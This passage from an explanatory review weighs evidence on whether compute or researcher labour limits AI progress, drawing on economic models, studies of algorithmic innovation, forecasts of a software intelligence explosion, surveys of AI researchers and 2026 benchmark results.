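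The data cannot settle which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. OpenAI's spending suggests that the true fraction was much higher. This alone would not bias the estimates if the fraction stayed constant at each company, but both estimates could be wrong if it changed.

Assuming a fixed ratio of research compute to training compute especially undermines the estimate near zero. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this assumption means a company can run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year. Because they also include training compute as an explanatory variable, compute appears on both sides of the equation and cancels out. The estimate then reflects only that the number of employees hardly varied with relative prices among company-years with similar training compute, which is weak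 evidence about whether researchers can do without experiments.

The wages and prices are uncertain too. Financial statements cover DeepMind's wages up to 2023 and OpenAI's from 2016 to 2018. Whitfill and Wu filled most of the gaps from job advertisements and salary websites. They also had to guess which chips each company was using. Their headcounts include sales and office staff as well as researchers.

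They repeated the analysis in several ways and described the results as qualitatively similar. Using only DeepMind's data, the estimates were 2.30 with raw compute and −0.01 with near-frontier experiments. But when they calculated the price of compute differently, the raw-compute estimate fell to 0.89. This is below 1, so the gains from extra labour would eventually reach a limit in that model as well.

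Companies may also have bought more compute for reasons unrelated to its price. Once scaling laws showed that larger models would work better, investors were willing to pay for them. An economist who attributes all the extra compute to cheaper chips will overestimate how readily companies replace research labour with compute.

### When small experiments are enough

Which of the two models is correct depends on how *x* changes as AI systems grow. If researchers always need experiments at a thousandth of full size, *x* stays at 1,000, and experiments have to grow as fast as training runs. But if an experiment of some fixed size, say 10^20 FLOP, always gives the right answer, *x* rises in proportion to training compute. This increase cancels the growth in the denominator, so the number of useful experiments depends only on raw research compute, and the more optimistic model is correct.

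Research effort can probably make up for scarce computing with some ideas but not others. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* compares two techniques that modern language models use. Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network, sped up the small networks of 2016 and still helps large ones. Multi-query attention, introduced in 2019, saves memory, but its developers tested it mainly on small models that had memory to spare, so its value was not obvious until models grew. A laboratory with few machines could have found and confirmed layer normalisation, but it would have had little reason to adopt multi-query attention.

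Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, measured how much computing algorithmic innovations have taken. He listed 36 innovations used in pre-training Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, or their predecessors. For each one, he added up the compute for the experiments reported in the original paper and estimated the combined speed of the chips used.

| Innovation | Compute for the published experiments | Speed of the hardware, in trillions of operations a second |
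|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text into tokens (2016) | 9 × 10^18 FLOP | 23 |
| Transformer (2017) | 4 × 10^19 FLOP | 85 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler formula for rescaling (2019) | 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP | 149 |
| ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's memory among chips (2020) | Negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP | 2,540 |

These are small amounts by later standards. An H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, so one could in principle repeat all the experiments in the Transformer paper in about 11 hours. Although ZeRO needed many chips at once, it needed hardly any calculation, because it does not change a model's results and nobody had to train a model to the end to test it. A quarter of the innovations used negligible compute for similar reasons.

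Barnett then estimated how many of the 36 innovations a legal limit on computing would have prevented. Capping the total compute for each innovation at the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out about half of them, as would limiting researchers to eight H100s. He concluded that such caps would probably not dramatically slow the improvement of methods, and that American export controls were unlikely to do so in rival countries.

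The conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. Published papers report the experiments that worked, and Barnett acknowledges that failures and early trials may have taken much more compute. If the inventors of the Transformer had tried 50 ideas at the same scale before finding a good one, the search would have used 2 × 10^21 FLOP. He also leaves out the earlier work that an innovation built on and later tests on larger models. However, he expects researchers under a compute cap to waste less.

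Half of the innovations need not account for half of the progress. Barnett weights each innovation equally, but Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the compute savings between 2012 and 2023 to two changes. The Transformer would still have been possible under either compute cap, but they estimate that most of its advantage appeared only in much larger training runs.

The compute needed for innovations also grew, by a factor of 2.5 a year among those that used more than a negligible amount. The compute a dollar could buy grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so spending per published innovation nearly doubled each year. If the trend continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP. A compute cap that was harmless in 2017 would then block a large share of new work, unless researchers turned to ideas they could test with less compute.

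### How a weak input can contribute the most

Substitution is about replacing one input with another. A related measure, the output elasticity, is the percentage by which output rises when one input rises by 1 percent and the others stay the same. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, put the output elasticity of computing at only 0.2, but concluded that Moore's law was the main driver of AI progress. Their formula is

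$$Y = A\,K^{0.2}L^{0.8}$$

where *Y* is research output, *K* is computing power, *L* is the number of researchers and *A* is a productivity factor. Ten percent more computing raises output by about 2 percent, and 10 percent more researchers raise it by about 8 percent. A manager who could have either at the same cost should choose the researchers.

However, computing power grew much faster than the research workforce. If it doubles every two years, it grows 32-fold in a decade. Since 32 to the power 0.2 is 2, computing alone would double research output every ten years, which is how quickly the numbers of AI papers and patents grew. Doubling output with people alone would have required 2.4 times as many researchers. An extra researcher adds a lot to output, but nobody can increase the supply of researchers 32-fold in ten years the way chipmakers increased computing power.

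Douglas and Verstyuk based their 0.2 elasticity for computing on what American research and development organisations spend on pay, not on a comparison of AI projects. In a competitive market, an input's share of income should equal its output elasticity. These organisations spend about 80 percent of the value they add on pay, which leaves a share of 0.2 for capital, and Douglas and Verstyuk treated all of that capital as computing. This method avoids choosing a number to fit the AI record, but a typical research organisation is a poor model for a frontier AI company. Research staff accounted for less than half the cost of the large models that Epoch AI studied, so the same reasoning would give computing an elasticity of roughly 0.5 to 0.7.

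The formula also fits some measures of progress much better than others. Performance on machine-learning tests doubled every two and a half to three years, far faster than the number of papers. Douglas and Verstyuk had assumed that AI received a constant share of all computing, but they suggest that its share may have grown. Sales by Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, rose from 3 percent of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 percent in 2022. The study provides stronger evidence that a weak input can largely determine the rate of progress than that computing is a weak input today.

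Their formula also assumes that $\sigma$ is exactly 1, which means that more labour always helps. It therefore can't be used to tell whether a shortage of computing would eventually stop progress.

### AI systems as research labour

If AI systems could do the research, the supply of researchers would no longer be limited. A company could run thousands of copies, and each improvement in its methods would let it run more or better ones on the same chips. If this feedback were strong enough, AI progress would keep speeding up without more chips or people, which economists call a software intelligence explosion.

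Whitfill and Wu show why $\sigma$ matters here. In their model, the quality of methods *A* improves at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{\phi} F^{\lambda}$$

where $\theta$ is a constant and *F* is research effort, as before. The exponent $\phi$ describes how earlier discoveries affect the rate of new ones, and $\lambda$ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If labour and compute are substitutes, AI labour can raise *F* without limit, and progress accelerates when $\phi + \lambda$ is greater than 1. If they are complements, the fixed supply of compute puts a ceiling on *F*. Progress can then keep accelerating only if $\phi$ alone is greater than 1. In that case, a constant team of human researchers would already produce ever faster progress, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

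In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call the findings on substituting research effort for computing inconclusive, and try to measure the feedback from better AI to AI research without relying on them. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which an efficiency gain of about 15 percent raises a model's score by one point. They also estimate that research inputs and the efficiency of AI methods have both grown about threefold a year, so 15 percent more efficiency has taken roughly 15 percent more research effort. For progress to sustain itself, each extra point must therefore increase the research effort of the company using the model by at least 15 percent. If it adds less, the next point takes longer.

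The estimate of the actual increase uses reports from Anthropic's staff, who said in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its programming tool Claude Code, the benefit was not clearly different from zero. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9 percent a point, compounded. To reach 15 percent a point, the staff would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

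Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, since it comes from people judging their own work. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times among technical workers. The threshold is also uncertain. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Ho has loosely guessed, and research inputs still triple, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and Anthropic's 9 percent would exceed it. The return on each new model may also be rising, so an average since early 2025 could understate the current return.

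Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its software. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic also reported that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Neither figure measures how fast Anthropic finds better methods. If researchers spent 40 percent of their time writing code and Claude eliminated that work, the rest would take 60 percent as long, so they would be about 1.7 times as fast. They would gain even less if they then had to wait for experiments to finish.

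METR tested AI research labour more directly by having AI agents try to speed up training in NanoGPT, a small program for training language models. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements, at roughly $2,500 in labour for each 1 percent gain in speed. The test covered only one program, and later agents may do better, but in this case more AI labour did not replace human labour for long.

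### Automated researchers and a fixed supply of chips

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to models in which enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. He divides research into many tasks, some of which AI can perform. The feedback can sustain itself only if AI becomes able to do more of the tasks and also does more work on the same chips.

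If AI could do half of all research tasks and had unlimited chips to run on, total research effort could rise only about sixfold, because people would still have to do the other half. If AI could do 90 percent of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times the original effort. Both figures use Tadepalli's main estimate of how well tasks can replace each other. But with a fixed number of chips and no gain in efficiency, a company that automates more tasks has to spread the same AI labour across more tasks.

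Tadepalli measures the share of tasks using METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that a model completes half the time. He assumes each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. He then compares both kinds of progress with the growth of research staff. A return above 1 is enough to sustain acceleration.

| Kind of progress | Return | 95 percent range |
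|---|---|---|
| AI can do more research tasks | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |
| AI does more work on the same chips | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Tadepalli repeated the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, and in 49 percent of cases both returns were above 1. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. The more reliable result is that efficiency is probably the tighter limit. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of cases, and learning its true growth rate would remove more of the uncertainty than learning everything else in the model.

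However, Tadepalli acknowledges that he leaves out experiment compute. His model uses chips only to run the automated researchers, not to train test models. The 49 percent figure therefore applies only to the narrower question of whether AI can replace human labour. Experiment compute also grew quickly in the years he studied and probably produced part of the efficiency gain. If research inputs as a whole tripled each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the return on efficiency would be 0.84 instead of 1.07, too low for acceleration to continue.

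Better methods may also need larger training runs before they improve capability. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which a model's capability equals its training compute multiplied by the smaller of two numbers, the quality of its methods and the training compute itself. With 10 units of compute, raising the quality of the methods from 2 to 10 raises capability from 20 to 100. Improving the methods further has no effect until training compute increases.

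Real methods are less rigid than this, and the problem may be smaller than past research suggests. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers developed methods for large scales because compute was growing. If it stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as those at universities already do, but nobody knows how many such methods remain to be found.

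A complete halt in the supply of chips is also an artificial assumption, because better models bring in more revenue, which companies can spend on more computing. Cunningham and colleagues expect this wider economic feedback to be slower than feedback through software, since earning the money and building the machines takes time.

### Data as a further limit

Even with enough chips, automated researchers might run short of training data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that this would slow them down but not stop progress from accelerating. Software progress means getting the same result from less compute and less data. Researchers can also reuse data across experiments, so they don't need more text for every new idea.

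Forethought sees two more serious difficulties. First, developers currently improve their data by paying experts for demonstrations or by selecting the best human writing, but once AI surpasses the experts, it will have to create better examples than any that exist. Second, AI will invent techniques that no textbook or website explains. Today's models learned about the Transformer from a huge number of articles and programs, and they would learn much less about a new technique from a few papers.

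Forethought replies that these difficulties would slow each stage of progress by about the same proportion. Suppose successive improvements would have taken 12, 8 and 5.3 months, each two thirds as long as the one before. If poor data makes every stage take 50 percent longer, the improvements take 18, 12 and 8 months, so progress still accelerates.

The argument depends on the data handicap staying constant. If it grew by 50 percent at each stage, it would exactly cancel the acceleration, and every stage would take equally long. Forethought gives plausible reasons to expect a constant handicap, such as AI learning to write its own training material, but no measurements.

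Forethought concedes that methods which work better with more compute are a bigger threat to its forecast. If methods would improve only half as fast without growth in training compute, the return on research would also halve, which could "very plausibly block" an explosion. Halving Tadepalli's return on efficiency would reduce it to 0.53, well below the threshold. The slowdown may be even greater, since Gundlach and colleagues' estimates imply that, on a logarithmic scale, a developer with a very small budget got little more than a third of the progress in methods that one with a 2023 budget did.

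### Forecasts if compute growth slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much a slowdown in compute would delay future AI systems. METR's time horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while the compute that OpenAI used for research and training also grew at a steady rate. They assumed that the horizon depends on effective compute, and that experiment compute is the only input to better methods. Slower compute growth then holds back both training and the discovery of new methods. This gives a simple rule:

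$$\text{future horizon growth} = \frac{\text{past horizon growth}}{\text{past compute growth}} \times \text{future compute growth}$$

If compute grows half as fast, so does the logarithm of the time horizon, and the horizon takes twice as long to double.

The paper applies the rule to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. If the old trend continued, AI would be able to complete tasks that take a person a month, with a 50 percent success rate, in 2029. With the slowdown, it would reach that point in 2033. For the same tasks at an 80 percent success rate, the delay is seven years. The paper describes the scenario as mainly illustrative.

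Harder goals are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown. Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months for 28 months and then every 14 months. A goal six doublings away takes 56 months instead of 42, a delay of 14 months. A goal eight doublings away takes 84 months instead of 56, a delay of 28 months.

Whitfill and colleagues checked the link between compute and the time horizon by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in the same family are built with nearly the same methods, so compute accounts for most of the differences between them. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation in time horizon within each combination of family and test, although the gains seemed to level off for the largest models. Adjusting for how well each model's size suited its amount of training text raised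 the figure to 95 percent. Two families are a small sample, and for most of the comparison the researchers had to estimate time horizons from other test scores.

The calendar dates are less reliable than the rule. According to METR's later figures, which Tadepalli used, the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that speed, AI would reach more of the goals before compute growth slowed, so the delays would be shorter.

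The more important assumption Whitfill and colleagues make is that experiment compute is the only input to better methods, which rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start. They note that the result would be the same if research labour slowed along with compute, which is plausible if a lack of money causes both slowdowns. But automated researchers could keep research labour growing even when the supply of chips did not.

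How much a compute slowdown slows overall growth depends on how heavily research relies on experiments. Suppose that more compute and better methods have each supplied half of the growth in effective compute, and that growth in compute then halves. If progress in methods depends only on experiment compute, overall growth falls by 50 percent. If it depends equally on compute and on labour that keeps growing at its old rate, overall growth falls by 37.5 percent. Even if researchers needed no experiments, overall growth would fall by 25 percent, because training runs would still grow more slowly. To avoid any slowdown, research labour would have to grow faster than before, and researchers would have to keep finding methods that work without larger machines.

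## What researchers themselves say

Economists use prices and headcounts to infer how much researchers depend on computing. Another way to find out is to ask the researchers. They know what has held up their own work, but they know less about the rest of the field and even less about what would have happened if hardware had improved more slowly.

### What held up their own projects

In 2022 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University surveyed AI researchers in the United States. It published the results in 2023 as *The Main Resource is the Human*, and *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) also describes the survey. CSET had collected addresses for 27,172 people who had published papers in leading journals and conferences and 3,894 who worked on AI in industry. It received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones, a response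 rate below 2 percent if it wrote to everyone on the list. Two thirds of those who finished the survey worked at universities.

Respondents rated what had mattered to the project they considered their most significant contribution in the past five years. Ninety percent rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important, compared with 52 percent for large amounts of compute and 51 percent for unique data. The 90 percent figure is weak evidence, since few people would say that their best work took no special skill. When respondents had to choose their first priority for a doubled budget, 52 percent chose hiring researchers, programmers or engineers, and about a fifth chose buying computing.

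Respondents also rejected or abandoned projects less often for lack of compute than for lack of data or people, and 43 percent had never rejected one because of compute. But 76 percent had at least sometimes revised a project because they had too little compute. A revised project still gets done, but the problem may be more serious if the revision makes an experiment too small to show whether an idea works.

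Researchers also choose projects that suit the computers they have. One respondent wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". Someone who does this will report few problems with compute, even if they might have attempted a different project on a larger machine. Respondents who already used a lot of compute worried most about getting enough in future, especially the academics among them.

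Academics and industry researchers reported similar numbers of processor-hours, though academics had spent less money. An hour on an old graphics card counts the same as an hour on a much faster new one, so the two groups may still have used different amounts of computation.

The survey also asked what had driven AI progress over the past decade and what would drive it over the next. The table gives the share of respondents who strongly agreed that each factor was important.

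| Factor | Past decade | Next decade |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
| More researchers | 32% | 35% |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

Respondents rated each factor separately, so the 59 percent figure does not show how many thought compute was the main cause. They may also have overstated the future importance of algorithms, because developing better algorithms is their own work. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes that CSET itself warned about self-interest in these answers.

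CSET concluded that talent was in some ways more important than compute for AI research. That fairly describes what the typical respondent needed in 2022, but it is a poor guide to what limited the most capable systems. Gelles and colleagues accepted that compute was holding back very large models, but thought this affected only a small minority of researchers. In an article for The Hill, Micah Musser, the lead author of CSET's report, urged commentators on AI to make policy proposals that respond to the whole field, "and not just to a few important but anomalous language models". Most respondents had answered about five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and such models soon became central to the field.

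### How much progress slower hardware would have cost

AI Impacts asked more directly about hardware and algorithms. In October 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading venues, 15 percent of those it contacted. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Respondents estimated how much less AI progress there would have been over the past decade if one of five inputs had been halved: researchers' effort, the fall in the cost of computing, work on training data, funding, or progress in algorithms.

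Respondents thought a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed AI progress the most, and that halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least. But the differences were modest, and Grace and colleagues thought the results counted against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant cause of progress.

The question halved researchers' effort, but for computing it supposed that costs had fallen about half as far on a logarithmic scale. If the price of computing really fell 16-fold over the decade, for example, it would have fallen only fourfold in this scenario, leaving computing four times as expensive at the end of the decade as it actually was at that point. Researchers' effort was reduced only by a factor of two, so a respondent who thought the two inputs equally useful should have named a larger loss for computing.

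"Half as much" progress in algorithms is ambiguous. If better methods cut the compute needed for some result 100-fold, half the progress could mean a 50-fold reduction or a tenfold one. The effects of hardware and algorithms are also hard to separate, because someone who believes that cheap machines helped people discover better algorithms would attribute the loss of some algorithms to slower hardware.

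Many respondents answered either that halving an input would have made no difference or that it would have wiped out all progress. Grace and colleagues suspected that some had misunderstood the question. The typical respondent had also worked in their area for only five years, half the period they were judging.

People are often wrong even about simpler hypothetical questions. METR (2026) notes that people in an early 2025 study overestimated AI's effect on the time their own tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points. They were judging work they had just done, which should be much easier than judging a whole field over ten years.

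Anyone who repeats the AI Impacts question now will have trouble separating research effort from computing. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI models for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Respondents might disagree about whether an AI agent that programs an experiment counts as research effort or computing.

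### How quickly the answers change

AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents to the 2022 survey gave this a 50 percent chance of happening by 2060. Just over a year later, that date was 2047. In the fourth survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024, it was 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

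The wording of a question affects forecasts even more than the date of the survey. In 2023, people asked to name a year for a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those asked to give a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. Asking about all occupations instead of all tasks moved the forecast from 2047 to 2116. Opinions about hardware and algorithms could well be just as sensitive to wording, though nobody seems to have tested this.

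The choice of respondents can also bias the answers in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about their field. But AI Impacts finds respondents through published papers, and the leading companies now publish less, so the fourth survey probably included too few of their staff. This matters because researchers' opinions tend to vary with their employer. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical than researchers at AI laboratories that AI would set off explosive growth.

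### Whether current methods are enough

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for a 2025 report on the future of AI research. TechSpot reports that 76 percent thought adding computing power and data to current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass human thinking. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 60 percent thought human-like reasoning would require systems that were at least half symbolic, meaning they work with explicit rules and concepts.

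A panel of 24 researchers wrote the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025. They thought current systems were poor at long-term planning, could not keep learning after training, and lacked a human-like memory of particular events. Francesca Rossi of IBM, who led the panel, argues in the company's *Beyond big models* that AI still struggles with fundamental reasoning.

The 76 percent were saying that scale is not sufficient. They could still believe that it is necessary, or that larger machines would help people find whatever is missing. The meaning of "current approaches" was also changing while the panel worked. Reasoning models first appeared in September 2024, and a respondent could have counted them as a new approach or as an extension of existing ones.

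In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers whether current methods are enough to reach AGI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4 percent thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4 percent thought current methods were enough, and 26.2 percent thought they might be. For superintelligence, which would far exceed the best human experts, 69.6 percent thought a breakthrough was needed, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*.

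The surveys behind the 76 and 52 percent figures used different samples and questions, so the fall may not mean that researchers are losing their doubts about scale. Cybernews had 103 respondents, which gives a margin of error of about ten points even if it chose them at random. Its respondents also disagreed about what AGI is, and 22.3 percent said it already existed, more than the share who said current methods were enough to build it.

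### Prominent positions and their interests

Ilya Sutskever helped build AlexNet and was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he called the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research and those from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said another age of research was beginning. He expected a further hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference but not to transform what AI can do. His main reason was that language models generalise badly, which he suspected was why they did much better on tests than in practice. He later added that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but something important would still be missing.

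Sutskever now runs Safe Superintelligence, which has raised $3 billion. OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 alone is many times larger, so his company can compete only if good ideas matter more than computing power.

Yann LeCun goes further and calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in September 2026. He thinks a machine has to learn how the physical world behaves, and that text is a poor source for this. He left Meta to start a company developing systems that learn about the physical world, so he too gains if investors lose faith in language models.

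Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, takes a position between these two and the advocates of scale. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying in January that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs" before AGI. He listed learning from a few examples, continual learning, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. His answer justifies Google's spending on both very large machines and a great deal of research.

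Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has made the best-known case for scale. In his February 2025 post *Three Observations*, he wrote that systems "that start to point to AGI are coming into view" (Fortune, 2025) and estimated that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If he is right, progress depends on who can afford ever more of those resources. Fortune points out that such predictions help to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, much of which companies like OpenAI need for data centres. By contrast, Liang Wenfeng's complaint about the ban on advanced chips concerned only his own company, DeepSeek.

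All four people who made general claims have money or influence at stake. That is a reason to look for evidence beyond their word, but not to favour either side.

### What the results of 2026 add

Scores on two tests rose sharply after most of these statements were made. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions, all of which people can solve. The best model scored 0.5 percent when the test came out in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent under the same standard conditions, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. QbitAI reported that the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent in September 2026. Epoch AI corrected the problems and dropped some between those dates, but that can't explain such a large rise.

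These gains are strong evidence against the view that current systems were close to their limit. Rossi's complaint about fundamental reasoning looks much weaker than it did in 2025. When a study finds that AI cannot do something, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recommends repeating the study on each new model, because almost every such finding describes a model that developers have since replaced.

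Sutskever's position is easier to defend, since he expected scaling to keep bringing improvements. His forecast about a hundredfold increase is hard to test yet, because even at the fivefold yearly growth that followed GPT-4, that increase would take almost three years. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out new rules, so Astra's score is some evidence against his claim that models generalise badly. But the puzzles are short, so success on them is weak evidence that a system can keep learning on a job for months.

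LeCun made his statement in the same month as Astra's results. Neither test requires a machine to act in the physical world, so the scores hardly bear on his main argument. Hassabis had already said that proposing important new conjectures is "much harder" than proving other people's. FrontierMath supplies the problems, so even a perfect score would not show that a machine can propose important conjectures.

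The scores also don't show how much of the gain came from better methods and how much from more compute. Astra and the best model of March differ in both, and developers seldom publish enough information to separate the two effects, so Altman can attribute the improvement to larger budgets and Sutskever to research that taught models to reason.

One comparison holds the trained model fixed. Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3, and 99.9 percent on the same day when the ARC Prize Foundation ran it with different software around it, including OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. The 37-point gain used no extra training compute. Better software may explain it, but the two scores alone can't rule out that the model also did more calculation per puzzle.
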